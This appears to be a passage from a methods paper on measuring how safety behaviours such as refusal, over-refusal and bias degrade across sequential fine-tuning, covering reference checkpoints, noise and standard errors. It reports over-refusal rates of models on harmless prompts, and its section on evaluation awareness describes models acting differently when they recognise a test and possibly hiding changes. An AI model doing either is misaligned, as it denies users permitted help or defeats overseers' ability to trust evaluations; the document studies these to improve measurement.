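The previous checkpoint is a convenient reference because the developer has usually just tested it, and the difference isolates the effect of the latest stage. But comparing with it doesn't limit total loss well, because the reference falls along with the model. If a developer accepts any stage that loses no more than 5% of the previous score, ten stages can reduce the score to 0.95^10, or about 60%, of its original value without failing a check. A refusal rate of 95% at M0 could fall to 57%. If the 5% limit applied to M0's score instead, any rate below 90.25% would fail.

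In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, using a method designed to protect safety. The model's safety score, an average of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias, was 91.4 at M0 and then 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6 after the five stages. No stage lowered the score by more than about 3%, so the model never exceeded a 5% limit on loss against the previous checkpoint. A 5% limit against M0 puts the minimum score at 86.8. The model fell below that at the third stage and finished 10.7% below M0.

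The method uses both references. During training, it penalizes departures from the previous checkpoint's output on safety examples. After each stage, it compares the model's refusal rate on 200 held-out prompts with M0's and adds safety training if the rate has fallen by more than 5%. In the main experiment, tightening this tolerance from 15% to 2% raised the final safety score from 82.7 to 85.8 and lowered the score on the new skills by 0.7 points.

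Even a fixed reference limits loss only in the score the developer checks, and this check doesn't cover truthfulness or bias. With the 5% tolerance, the check led to extra training only 3 times in 15 stages (five runs of three stages each), although the average safety score had fallen 6.8% by the third stage.

The same problem arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, calls it bio-creep. If drug B is almost as good as drug A, and drug C is almost as good as drug B, C may be noticeably worse than A even though no trial has shown it. The article recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against a placebo. For language models, the remedy is to keep M0 itself as well as its scores, so the developer can retest it whenever the judge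 or the test prompts change.

### Upward bias in the best score so far

Average forgetting uses the best earlier score as its reference. The trouble is that every measured score contains some noise, and the highest of several scores tends to be one that got lucky. If the earlier checkpoints are all equally good, and their noise is independent and normally distributed, the best measured score exceeds the true one by the following amounts on average:

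| Number of earlier checkpoints | Expected excess, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Average forgetting is measured from the best score among the earlier checkpoints, so noise alone can make it positive. If a model goes through four stages of fine-tuning and loses nothing, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, average forgetting over the four earlier checkpoints (M0 to M3) comes out at about 2.1 points. With ten stages it would be about 3.1, so a longer sequence appears to cause more forgetting. Averaging over many properties doesn't remove the error because it has the same sign for every property.

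Only noise that the checkpoints don't share has this effect. If they all answer the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers every score, and that drop mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Randomness in the sampled answers differs between checkpoints, so it doesn't cancel.

One way to avoid upward bias is to choose the best checkpoint using half of the prompts and take its reference score from the other half. Chaudhry and colleagues mention another option, the average of the earlier scores, which also avoids this bias. But the average understates a steady decline. If refusal goes from 95% to 90%, 85% and finally 80%, the average of the first three is 90%, and the loss appears to be 10 points instead of 15.

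A checkpoint can also have a high score and still be unfit for use. M1 in the opening example might have reached 98% by also refusing many harmless requests. If the next stage had undone that change, the return to M0's behaviour would count as forgetting under the best-so-far reference.

Replacing the maximum with a fixed reference doesn't help if we then average gains and losses separately, as Yang and colleagues do in *PATH-Bench*. If noise alone gives the difference between two test results a standard deviation of 5 points, an agent that never changed would show, on average, 2 points of backward transfer and 2 points of forgetting. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer cancels these errors on average.

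### The retention ratio and the pretrained model

Guo and colleagues summarise their main result as a retention ratio, the final score divided by the reference score. After three stages it was 85.2 / 91.4, or 93.2%.

As with attack success rates, how large a decline looks depends on whether we count successes or failures. A fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 80% retains 84% of refusals but makes failures four times as common. The 93.2% also looks less reassuring when we measure the distance from a perfect score, which grew by 72%, from 8.6 points to 14.8.

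The retention ratio also treats a score of zero as the point where nothing is left. A model without alignment training may still refuse some requests, or fail to give harmful answers for other reasons. The remedy is to measure from the pretrained model's score, much as preference accuracy is better measured from the neutral 50%:

Share of the alignment gain kept = (final score − pretrained score) / (M0 score − pretrained score)

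For the same fall from 95% to 80%, the result depends on where the pretrained model started:

| Pretrained model's refusal rate | Share of the alignment gain kept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 57% |

Drug regulators' guidelines typically use a similar share, with the aim of preserving at least 50% of the existing drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment Effects on an Average*. Regulators also set a margin based on the smallest clinically acceptable difference, and they apply whichever margin is narrower. Both limits would be useful here. With a pretrained score of 20% and an M0 score of 95%, preserving half the gain would allow refusal to fall to 57.5%, which few developers would accept. A limit of 5 points below M0 would be narrower, so it would apply instead.

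Testing the pretrained model also shows whether the test can detect a loss. If the pretrained model scores 94% on a safety test and M0 scores 95%, a model that had lost the whole effect of its alignment training would still have a retention ratio of 99%. *Through the looking glass* describes a similar weakness in non-inferiority trials, where finding no difference between two drugs may only mean that the trial couldn't distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. The European Medicines Agency has therefore suggested including a placebo group wherever possible.

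Using the pretrained model as the only reference has several problems. It hasn't learned to answer requests reliably and may continue the user's text or produce something unrelated, which a judge is likely to mark as harmless. Its score then partly measures a lack of ability. If the gain from alignment is small, dividing by it makes the ratio very sensitive to noise. The ratio can also fall below zero, because fine-tuning may teach the model to follow instructions that the pretrained model couldn't. With a pretrained score of 60% and an M0 score of 95%, a final score of 50% gives −29%. Many developers also don't have access to the pretrained version of the model they fine-tune.

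### When M0 already has a fault

Staying close to M0 is only desirable where M0 behaves well. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested cases where it doesn't, using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any further fine-tuning, Mistral complied with 52.1% of harmful requests. Llama complied with only 5.8% but refused 72.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but designed to look dangerous.

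Each model learned the same three tasks as before, with 5,000 examples per task. Training changed only a small set of added weights, which the researchers merged into the model after every stage. They compared four conditions:

- **Plain fine-tuning** used only the task examples.
- **Supervised replay** added 500 stored examples to every stage, of which 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless look-alike with a helpful answer. The model learned to produce these answers.
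- **Distillation** used the same 500 examples but trained the model to match M0's scores for every possible next token.
- **The combined condition** used both kinds of training signal.

The stored examples included only harmful requests that M0 had refused and harmless ones it had helped with. The table shows the results at M3, in per cent, averaged over three of the six task orders. XSTest is another set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

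| Model | Condition | Attack success rate | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | M0 | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| | Plain | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| | Supervised replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| | Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| | Combined | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama | M0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| | Plain | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| | Supervised replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
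| | Distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| | Combined | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

(The 33.5% given earlier for Llama after plain fine-tuning is the average over all six orders. Every one of them ended with a higher attack success rate than M0's, on both models.)

Distillation kept both models near M0, so it looks best if the aim is to minimise change. But it also left Mistral complying with almost half of the harmful requests and Llama refusing three quarters of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Supervised replay changed Mistral far more, but it also increased over-refusal, as described earlier.

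The effects of supervised replay and distillation were not additive. On Mistral, replay lowered the attack success rate by 68.6 points compared with plain fine-tuning, but by only 39.6 points when added to distillation, which had already prevented the rise. The mix of stored examples also matters. In the two task orders tested with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was 11 to 15 points lower, and the attack success rate was 1 to 6 points higher.

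The main contrast appears robust. Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave similar results, and so did a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B-IT. In the Gemma test, distillation left the attack success rate at 2.1%, the same as M0's, while supervised replay lowered it to 1.2% and raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 79.0% to 91.6%. Plain fine-tuning used fewer weight updates than the other conditions, but giving it the same number changed its average rates by at most 3.3 points. All the labels came from automatic judges, whose errors on these answers are unknown.

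The retention ratio hides most of the difference between the two models. If we count answers that the judge did not label harmful, plain fine-tuning gives a ratio of 0.63 for Mistral and 0.65 for Llama. But the attack success rate rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 32.5 on Llama, where it became more than six times as high. Supervised replay on Mistral has a ratio of 2.07. A ratio above 1 measures improvement rather than retention, so it needs a different name.

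For the newly learned tasks, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured forgetting from the best score to the final one, because a comparison with M0 shows whether a model learned a task but not whether it later forgot any of it. Mistral's code score, for example, rose from 9.8 at M0 to between 53 and 54 in every condition. Forgetting from the best score averaged up to 2.3 points with plain fine-tuning and at most 1.2 with the three other methods. These averages are small enough that the upward bias from using the best score as the reference matters.

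Comparing the models' internal activations with M0's leads to the same problem as comparing their answers. The researchers computed a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, the cosine similarity between this direction and M0's was 0.976 after distillation and 0.718 after supervised replay, where 1 means no change in direction. The supervised replay model had changed more, and it was the one with an attack success rate of 1.0%.

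They also tested SafeLoRA, which uses the difference between the aligned and the pretrained weights to decide which parts of an update to keep. With the default setting in these experiments, it lowered Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% with plain fine-tuning to 20.3%, but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the same setting left the attack success rate slightly higher than plain fine-tuning did. A stricter setting lowered it from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to M0's own rate, in one task order.

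### When a departure from M0 is a gain

Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 61.3 points after plain fine-tuning. This is a large improvement for a model that had refused far too much, but the fine-tuned model also complied with many more harmful requests, so some of the apparent gain probably comes from a general decline in refusing. Mistral changed in the opposite direction after supervised replay, refusing more requests of all kinds.

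A change in one of these rates should therefore count as a clear gain only if the other has not worsened. None of the eight fine-tuned results in the table improves on M0 in all three columns. Llama after distillation comes closest, with slightly lower rates in two columns and a rise of 2.5 points in the third. In the other cases, a developer has to decide how much over-refusal to accept in exchange for fewer harmful answers, and can't work that out from M0's scores.

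An improvement should also appear on more than one test set. Averaged over all six orders, the combined condition brought Llama's attack success rate below M0's on the main set of harmful requests. On a different set, from OR-Bench, the rate was higher than M0's, at 4.7% compared with 4.1%.

How to interpret a change from M0 also depends on the purpose of the measurement. If a hospital has approved M0 for use and wants to confirm that an update has not changed it, a large change in either direction is a reason to repeat the approval tests. A developer who knows that M0 complies too often wants a change in one direction and can specify how large it should be. In both cases, it is best to record which changes will count as gains for each property before testing the new checkpoint.

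### Standards from outside the sequence

We need a reference from outside the model's own history to judge whether M0 was good enough. It can be a fixed limit or another system. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses both in its AILuminate safety benchmark. The top grade, Excellent, requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. The other grades depend on a reference system. A chatbot is Good if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as that system, and Poor if it produces more than 3 times as many. MLCommons builds this reference from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

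Grades this broad are unsuitable for measuring retention. If the reference system had a violation rate of 2%, a model's rate could rise from 1.1% to 2.9% and its grade would still be Good. Because the grade depends on other systems, it can also change when the model doesn't. If better open models brought the reference rate down to 1%, a model with a constant rate of 1.8% would drop from Good to Fair. A fixed limit avoids this problem, although someone has to justify the number.

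The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI limits which models may serve as a reference. The chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under the rules in *AI Act Documents*, a company can avoid parts of a full risk assessment by showing that a new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

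These rules make gradual loss harder to miss. A new model that skipped part of the assessment because it was similar to an older one can't become the reference for the next. The exception for older models is weaker, since they don't need a full assessment. The chapter also requires a safety margin for measurement error. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

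A developer could apply the same principle to M0 and use it as the reference for an alignment property only after it passes a test of that property against a fixed limit. Llama's M0 might then qualify as the reference for refusal of harmful requests but not for over-refusal.

### Which references to report

The choice of reference should follow from the decision that the measurement has to inform:

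| Decision | Reference |
|---|---|
| Whether fine-tuning damaged the aligned model | M0 |
| Which stage did the damage | Previous checkpoint |
| Whether a round of alignment training lasted | Score right after that round |
| Whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint | Best score so far, measured again on fresh prompts |
| Which method preserved more of what alignment training achieved | M0 and the pretrained model |
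| Whether to release the model | Outside standard |

For most studies of alignment, M0 should be one reference, because it stays fixed and the resulting differences add up over the stages. A second reference is worth reporting because a single difference can hide an earlier gain or a later loss. In *PATH-Bench*, for example, the agent that looks up similar past tasks ended on average 5.30 points below its post-warm-up score on programming problems, as calculated earlier. Yang and colleagues also compared its final score with its score before any experience, and it was 0.70 points ahead. Together, the two figures imply that the warm-up added 6.00 points and that the agent later lost nearly all of them.

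For a decision about release, the most useful second reference is an outside standard. Suppose a developer allows an attack success rate of at most 10% and an over-refusal rate of at most 20% on OR-Bench-Hard. These invented limits give the following picture of four of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results:

| Result | Attack success rate, change from M0 | Within 10%? | Over-refusal, change from M0 | Within 20%? |
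|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, distillation | −5.4 | No | +5.1 | Yes |
| Mistral, supervised replay | −51.1 | Yes | +53.4 | No |
| Llama, distillation | −0.9 | Yes | +2.5 | No |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | +32.5 | No | −61.3 | Yes |

Both Mistral after supervised replay and Llama after distillation refuse too many harmless requests, but for different reasons. Mistral's M0 was within the limit, so the fine-tuning caused the problem, and a different mix of stored examples might avoid it. Llama's M0 was already far over the limit, so its developer has to correct the original alignment before trying to retain it.

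## Telling lost behaviour from noise and from other causes

A change in score, or the lack of one, doesn't prove whether a model has lost a behaviour. The score can fall through random variation when the model hasn't changed, and it can stay the same when gains on some prompts cancel losses on others. The analysis should therefore start with individual test items.

### Counting losses and gains item by item

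In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after a round of training. The item-level loss is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and the item-level gain is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in the average score is the gain minus the loss, so an average can stay at 80% while the model loses 15% of the questions and gains another 15%. Harmon and colleagues argue that such losses and gains shouldn't cancel, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. (They call the item-level gain "backward transfer", which elsewhere means the average change.)

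On a multiple-choice test, some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. The correction for this assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random, which produces k − 1 wrong guesses for every right one. If a0 and a1 are the accuracies before and after training, then

Loss expected from guessing = (1 − a0) / (k − 1) × (1 − a1)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% with no item-level gains, so the item-level loss is 10%. The share of lucky guesses before training is 0.20 / 3 = 0.067, and the share of wrong answers afterwards is 0.30. Their product is 0.02, which leaves a corrected loss of 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The 2025 paper and its conference version, Harmon and colleagues (2026), both give "about 6%" for this example, but their formula gives 8%. The correction subtracts the same amount from the item-level gain and replaces any negative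 result with zero.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after training, on tests that cover about 100 subjects. They call a loss of 10% to 20% moderate. Further pre-training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate losses and few gains. Training models to follow instructions also caused low to moderate losses, with the largest in culture and general knowledge, but clear gains in mathematics. In models already trained to follow instructions, reasoning training on small datasets changed little, while larger datasets gave mixed results. For some coding models, the fall in the average score was low even though the item-level loss was moderate.

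However, the correction can be much too small, because it treats the questions a model guesses at before training as unrelated to those it gets wrong afterwards. Often a model has to guess at the same questions both times. Suppose an unchanged model has 80% accuracy on questions with four options. Under the assumptions above, 73.3% of its answers come from knowledge and 26.7% are guesses. If it guesses afresh in a second run, 0.267 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of its answers will change from right to wrong, and another 5% from wrong to right. The formula gives only 0.067 × 0.20 = 1.3% for each. Running the unchanged model twice would measure the actual rate without any assumptions about guessing.

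### Running the same checkpoint twice

Labels in refusal tests vary at random, even though these tests have no answer options to guess from. A model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next, and a judge may give the same answer different labels.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most likely next token, the label varied across the five runs for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, it varied for 12.6% to 23.6%. The judge caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5 at temperature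 0.

Answers vary at temperature 0 because a server processes several prompts together, and the make-up of the batch affects how it rounds numbers. A rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of answers were identical from run to run, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal labels flipped. The flips nearly cancelled out in the average, so comparing two averages would have missed most of them.

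To separate such flips from real changes, we can run both checkpoints twice on the same prompts. In this invented example with 240 harmful requests, the model complies with 60 in every run, so the attack success rate is always 25%:

| Runs compared | Refused, then complied | Complied, then refused | All flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 and M0 again | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| M1 and M1 again | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| M0 and M1 | 36 | 36 | 72 |

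Noise accounts for about 18 flips, the mean of the first two rows. The remaining 54, or 22.5% of the prompts, are more than noise would produce, and half of them are losses, even though the average hasn't changed.

This subtraction has a simple interpretation. Let p0 and p1 be the chances that one prompt gets a "complied" label at M0 and at M1. Two runs of M0 disagree with probability 2 × p0 × (1 − p0), and the same formula with p1 applies to M1. A run of M0 and a run of M1 disagree with probability p0 × (1 − p1) + p1 × (1 − p0). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves

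Excess flips = (p1 − p0)², averaged over the prompts

The expected excess is therefore zero only if no prompt's chance has changed. A switch from certain refusal to certain compliance adds 1 to it, but a rise from 10% to 30% adds only 0.04, so the excess tends to underestimate how many prompts changed.

Estimating noise requires repeated runs of the fine-tuned model as well as M0, because fine-tuning can make a model less consistent. When Fraser and colleagues repeated a refusal test five times on the same models, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

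The subtraction gives a total but doesn't show which prompts account for it. To identify them, we can adapt a check that Harmon and colleagues ran on their own correction, and keep only prompts whose label is the same in both runs of M0 and the same in both runs of M1. A prompt with a constant 20% chance of compliance will look like a loss in 16% of single comparisons (0.8 × 0.2) but in only 2.6% under this rule (0.8² × 0.2²). Someone should then read the remaining prompts to see how serious the new failures are.

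Lowering the temperature can reduce the noise, but it also changes the behaviour being measured, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it unless the low temperature is itself of interest. At temperature 0, a model whose chance of complying rises from 10% to 40% would probably refuse both before and after the change, and the test would miss the loss.

### Standard errors of a rate and of a difference

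Repeated runs reveal the noise in answers and labels, but not the noise from the choice of prompts. The prompts usually stand for a much wider range of requests, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different rate. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this error, is for a single rate p on n prompts

Standard error of a rate = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Mistral's attack success rate at M0 was 52.1% on 240 prompts. The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 240), or about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 46% to 58%.

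Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts cancels much of this error. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and then the standard error of those differences. With yes-or-no labels, this needs only the item-level loss L and gain G:

Standard error of a paired difference = √[(L + G − (L − G)²) / n]

Suppose a model newly complies with 24 of 240 requests and newly refuses 6, which raises its attack success rate from 25% to 32.5%. L is 0.10 and G is 0.025, so the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% interval for the rise is 3.1 to 11.9 points. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate prompt sets would give a standard error of 4.1 points and an interval from −0.6 to 15.6 points, which includes zero. If a study publishes only the two rates, readers can compute only the wider interval.

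Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the error further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, variation between answers to the same question typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together lowered it to between 2 and 4.

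These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Rewordings of the same request are not, so the calculation should treat each group of rewordings as one unit. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

A report of "no change" should also state the smallest change the test could have detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses 2.8 standard errors as the smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time. For the example above, that is about 6 points, and halving it would take four times as many prompts. Kaplan's own test had 30 questions on whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, each in six wordings, and 35 harmful requests. On the questions, it could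 detect changes of about 3 points when the model nearly always gave the desired answer, and of 6.5 to 11 points otherwise. On the harmful requests, it could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so a set of that size would miss many real losses of refusal.

The standard errors above describe two particular checkpoints. A claim about a training method also has to allow for variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After four passes over the data, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. A developer who trained only one model with each of two methods could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the method.

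### Who bears the loss

A loss can be real and still fall mostly on one group of people. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) define a measure of this:

Biased forgetting for group g = loss on items about group g − average loss on all items

One study trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B on two tasks in sequence, one concerning safety and the other a general capability, with 2,261 examples for each. When the model learned to recognise toxic statements and then trained on school science questions, its accuracy on the first task fell by 6.9 points on average. Its accuracy on statements about Muslims fell by 14.3 points, so biased forgetting, the difference between the group's drop and the average drop, was 7.4 points. Muslims were also the worst-affected group after each of the two other capability tasks, with biased forgetting of 4.8 and 10.1 points.

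Reporting only the worst group exaggerates the disparity, for the same reason that using the best score so far exaggerates forgetting. If 13 groups all lose the same amount and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the worst group will appear to lose about 5 points more than average. The value of 4.8 could therefore be mostly noise. The same group came last in all three sequences, which is better evidence of a real disparity, although the sequences share one set of starting scores and aren't fully independent. A developer could apply the measure to kinds of harm as well as to groups of people, but each kind needs enough prompts, because a rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points with 20 prompts.

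Ung and colleagues also tested whether the order of training matters. The table gives the loss on whichever task came first, in percentage points:

| Capability task | Safety task | Loss of capability when it came first | Loss of safety when it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | ToxiGen (toxic statements) | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC | BBQ (social stereotypes) | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues (replies to feedback) | 0.4 | 3.2 |
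| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no) | ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

Safety performance fell more than capability performance in every pair, and Ung and colleagues conclude that models forget safety training more when capability training follows it than the other way round. The evidence for this is weaker on the yes-or-no test, CommonsenseQA 2.0, because the model scored only 61.1% after learning it, 11.1 points better than guessing, and so had little to lose. It lost 84% of that margin over guessing when ToxiGen training followed. In the opposite order, it lost 92% of its margin on ToxiGen, which is nearly the same. In the pair with BBQ, which has three answer options, the model lost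 more of its margin on the capability task (67%) than on BBQ (21%). The pairs with ARC still support the conclusion, since the model had plenty of science knowledge to lose and kept almost all of it.

### Recovery after a little retraining

A model can stop showing a behaviour without losing what it learned. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting. They distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to a task. They propose that new training often disrupts only the task alignment.

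Their clearest evidence comes from a model they pretrained on facts about 100,000 fictional people and then taught to answer questions about them. When they began training it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. After they briefly retrained it on half of the original questions, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. It still reached 96% when they retrained the model after it had finished training on the new people. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts.

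They report a similar recovery for refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought its safety score back to about 99%.

This is weaker evidence of retention than the biographies provide. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, but a model may be able to learn a general rule of refusing from ten examples, even if nothing of its earlier safety training remains. The experiment therefore needs a control that learned no refusals in the first place, such as the pretrained model. The quantity to compare is

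Recovered share = (score after brief retraining − score before it) / (M0 score − score before it)

Suppose M0 refuses 95% of harmful requests, a fine-tuned checkpoint refuses 40%, and ten examples raise that to 90%. The recovered share is 50 / 55, or 91%. If the same ten examples raise the pretrained model from 30% to 85%, the examples probably taught the refusals. If they raise it only to 45%, the fine-tuned checkpoint had probably kept much of what it learned. Both models should also be tested for over-refusal, and the harmful test requests should cover subjects that the ten examples don't.

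Knowing how much of a lost behaviour can be recovered helps a developer choose a repair, but the score table should still show the measured loss, with the recovered share next to it. This includes the loss of honesty in Shi and colleagues' experiments, even though honesty recovered quickly.

### Changes in format and settings

A test can show a false loss when fine-tuning changes how a model presents its answers. Harmon and colleagues found that some coding models put their answers to general-knowledge questions inside a piece of code, where the scoring program couldn't find them. The apparent forgetting was large when the prompt contained only the question, but much smaller when it also included a few worked examples in the expected format. Using a language model to extract the answers also corrected some extreme results.

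Worked examples are a poor remedy in tests of refusal or honesty, because an example of a refusal encourages more refusals. For this reason, Harmon and colleagues ran safety tests only on pairs in which both models had learned to follow instructions. They suggest using examples that show the format without revealing content. It also helps to put the harmful requests into the new task's format, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest. A loss that appears only in the original format or only in the new one depends on the format, though it may still matter if users will encounter that format.

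Unfinished answers cause a similar problem. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan found that it almost never reached its 8,000-token limit before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the test prompts. Counting unfinished answers as safe would make such a model look better, and discarding them would remove the prompts that took the longest reasoning. Evaluations should report the share of unfinished answers separately.

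A setting that stays the same throughout can also hide a loss. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 medical questions, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows how far the share of desired answers on the self-interest questions fell, in points, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
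|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unaffected with reasoning on, but the same weights had lost 30 points with reasoning off. Measurements of the model's internal activations also changed steadily with the harmful share, which supports the result with reasoning off. About 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change at 75%. Since operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, a developer should test each checkpoint with reasoning on and off.

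Kaplan's choice of reference also helps to identify the cause of a loss. With reasoning off, the model fine-tuned only on correct advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than that of the original model, M0. The figure is imprecise because there were only 35 requests, but if the paper had compared only with M0, the loss would have seemed to come from the harmful answers, when correct answers cause it too. Comparing with a second model, fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data, shows how much of the loss since M0 came from the harmful content.

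As another control, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to a set of ordinary questions. The model ended up far less harmful than when they trained it on answers written by people. New content or a new style therefore seems to cause most of the damage, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same request from a user. That may be false if the model recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead for this reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

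Test recognition can distort a difference between checkpoints in two ways. Let r be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, t its rate of harmful answers on those prompts, and u its rate on prompts it takes to be real. Then

Measured rate = r × t + (1 − r) × u

Suppose t is 2%, u is 20%, and the model recognises 20% of the prompts at M0. The measured attack success rate is 0.4 + 16 = 16.4%. If fine-tuning raises recognition to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1.2 + 8 = 9.2%. The model appears to have improved by 7.2 points, although it treats real users exactly as before. Fine-tuning that reduces recognition would produce a false loss.

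When recognition stays constant, the measured rate understates a real change. If r stays at 60% while u rises 20 points, from 20% to 40%, the measured rate rises only 8 points, from 9.2% to 17.2%.

How often this happens in practice is uncertain, because recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Two judges rated Kaplan's prompts 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test, yet answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no more than answers to the others. In one condition, the model mentioned on 75% of prompts that it was being tested, and its answers did not become less aligned. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that such mentions have little effect on behaviour. These results don't rule out that a model could hide a change on purpose, which Kaplan did not test.

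Counting how often a model mentions being tested at each checkpoint takes little effort, and a large change in the count is a warning that the checkpoints' scores may not be comparable. The count misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't say so. A stronger check is to add prompts from real use, with the same kinds of request as the test set. If the loss is much larger on those prompts, the test scores understate the loss users will see.

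## Summarising the whole sequence of checkpoints

A model fine-tuned in several stages has a loss at every checkpoint, but backward transfer uses only the last one. Two models can therefore get the same score even if one was unsafe for most of the sequence. Averaging over the sequence, as learning-curve area does, includes the earlier checkpoints, but the original formula for learning-curve area has to be changed first.

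### Why learning-curve area needs a reference level

Learning-curve area averages accuracy over the first few mini-batches of each new task, so it is high when a model learns quickly from a low start. An alignment property starts high because the model learned it before M0, so the area mostly measures the starting level. If one model's refusal rate falls steadily from 95% to 80% during a stage while another's stays at 80%, their average rates are 87.5% and 80%, and the model that lost 15 percentage points gets the better score. The usual window is also too short. Chaudhry and colleagues recommend a small number of mini-batches to compare how well models learn from few examples, but a loss of refusal can build up over hundreds of updates.

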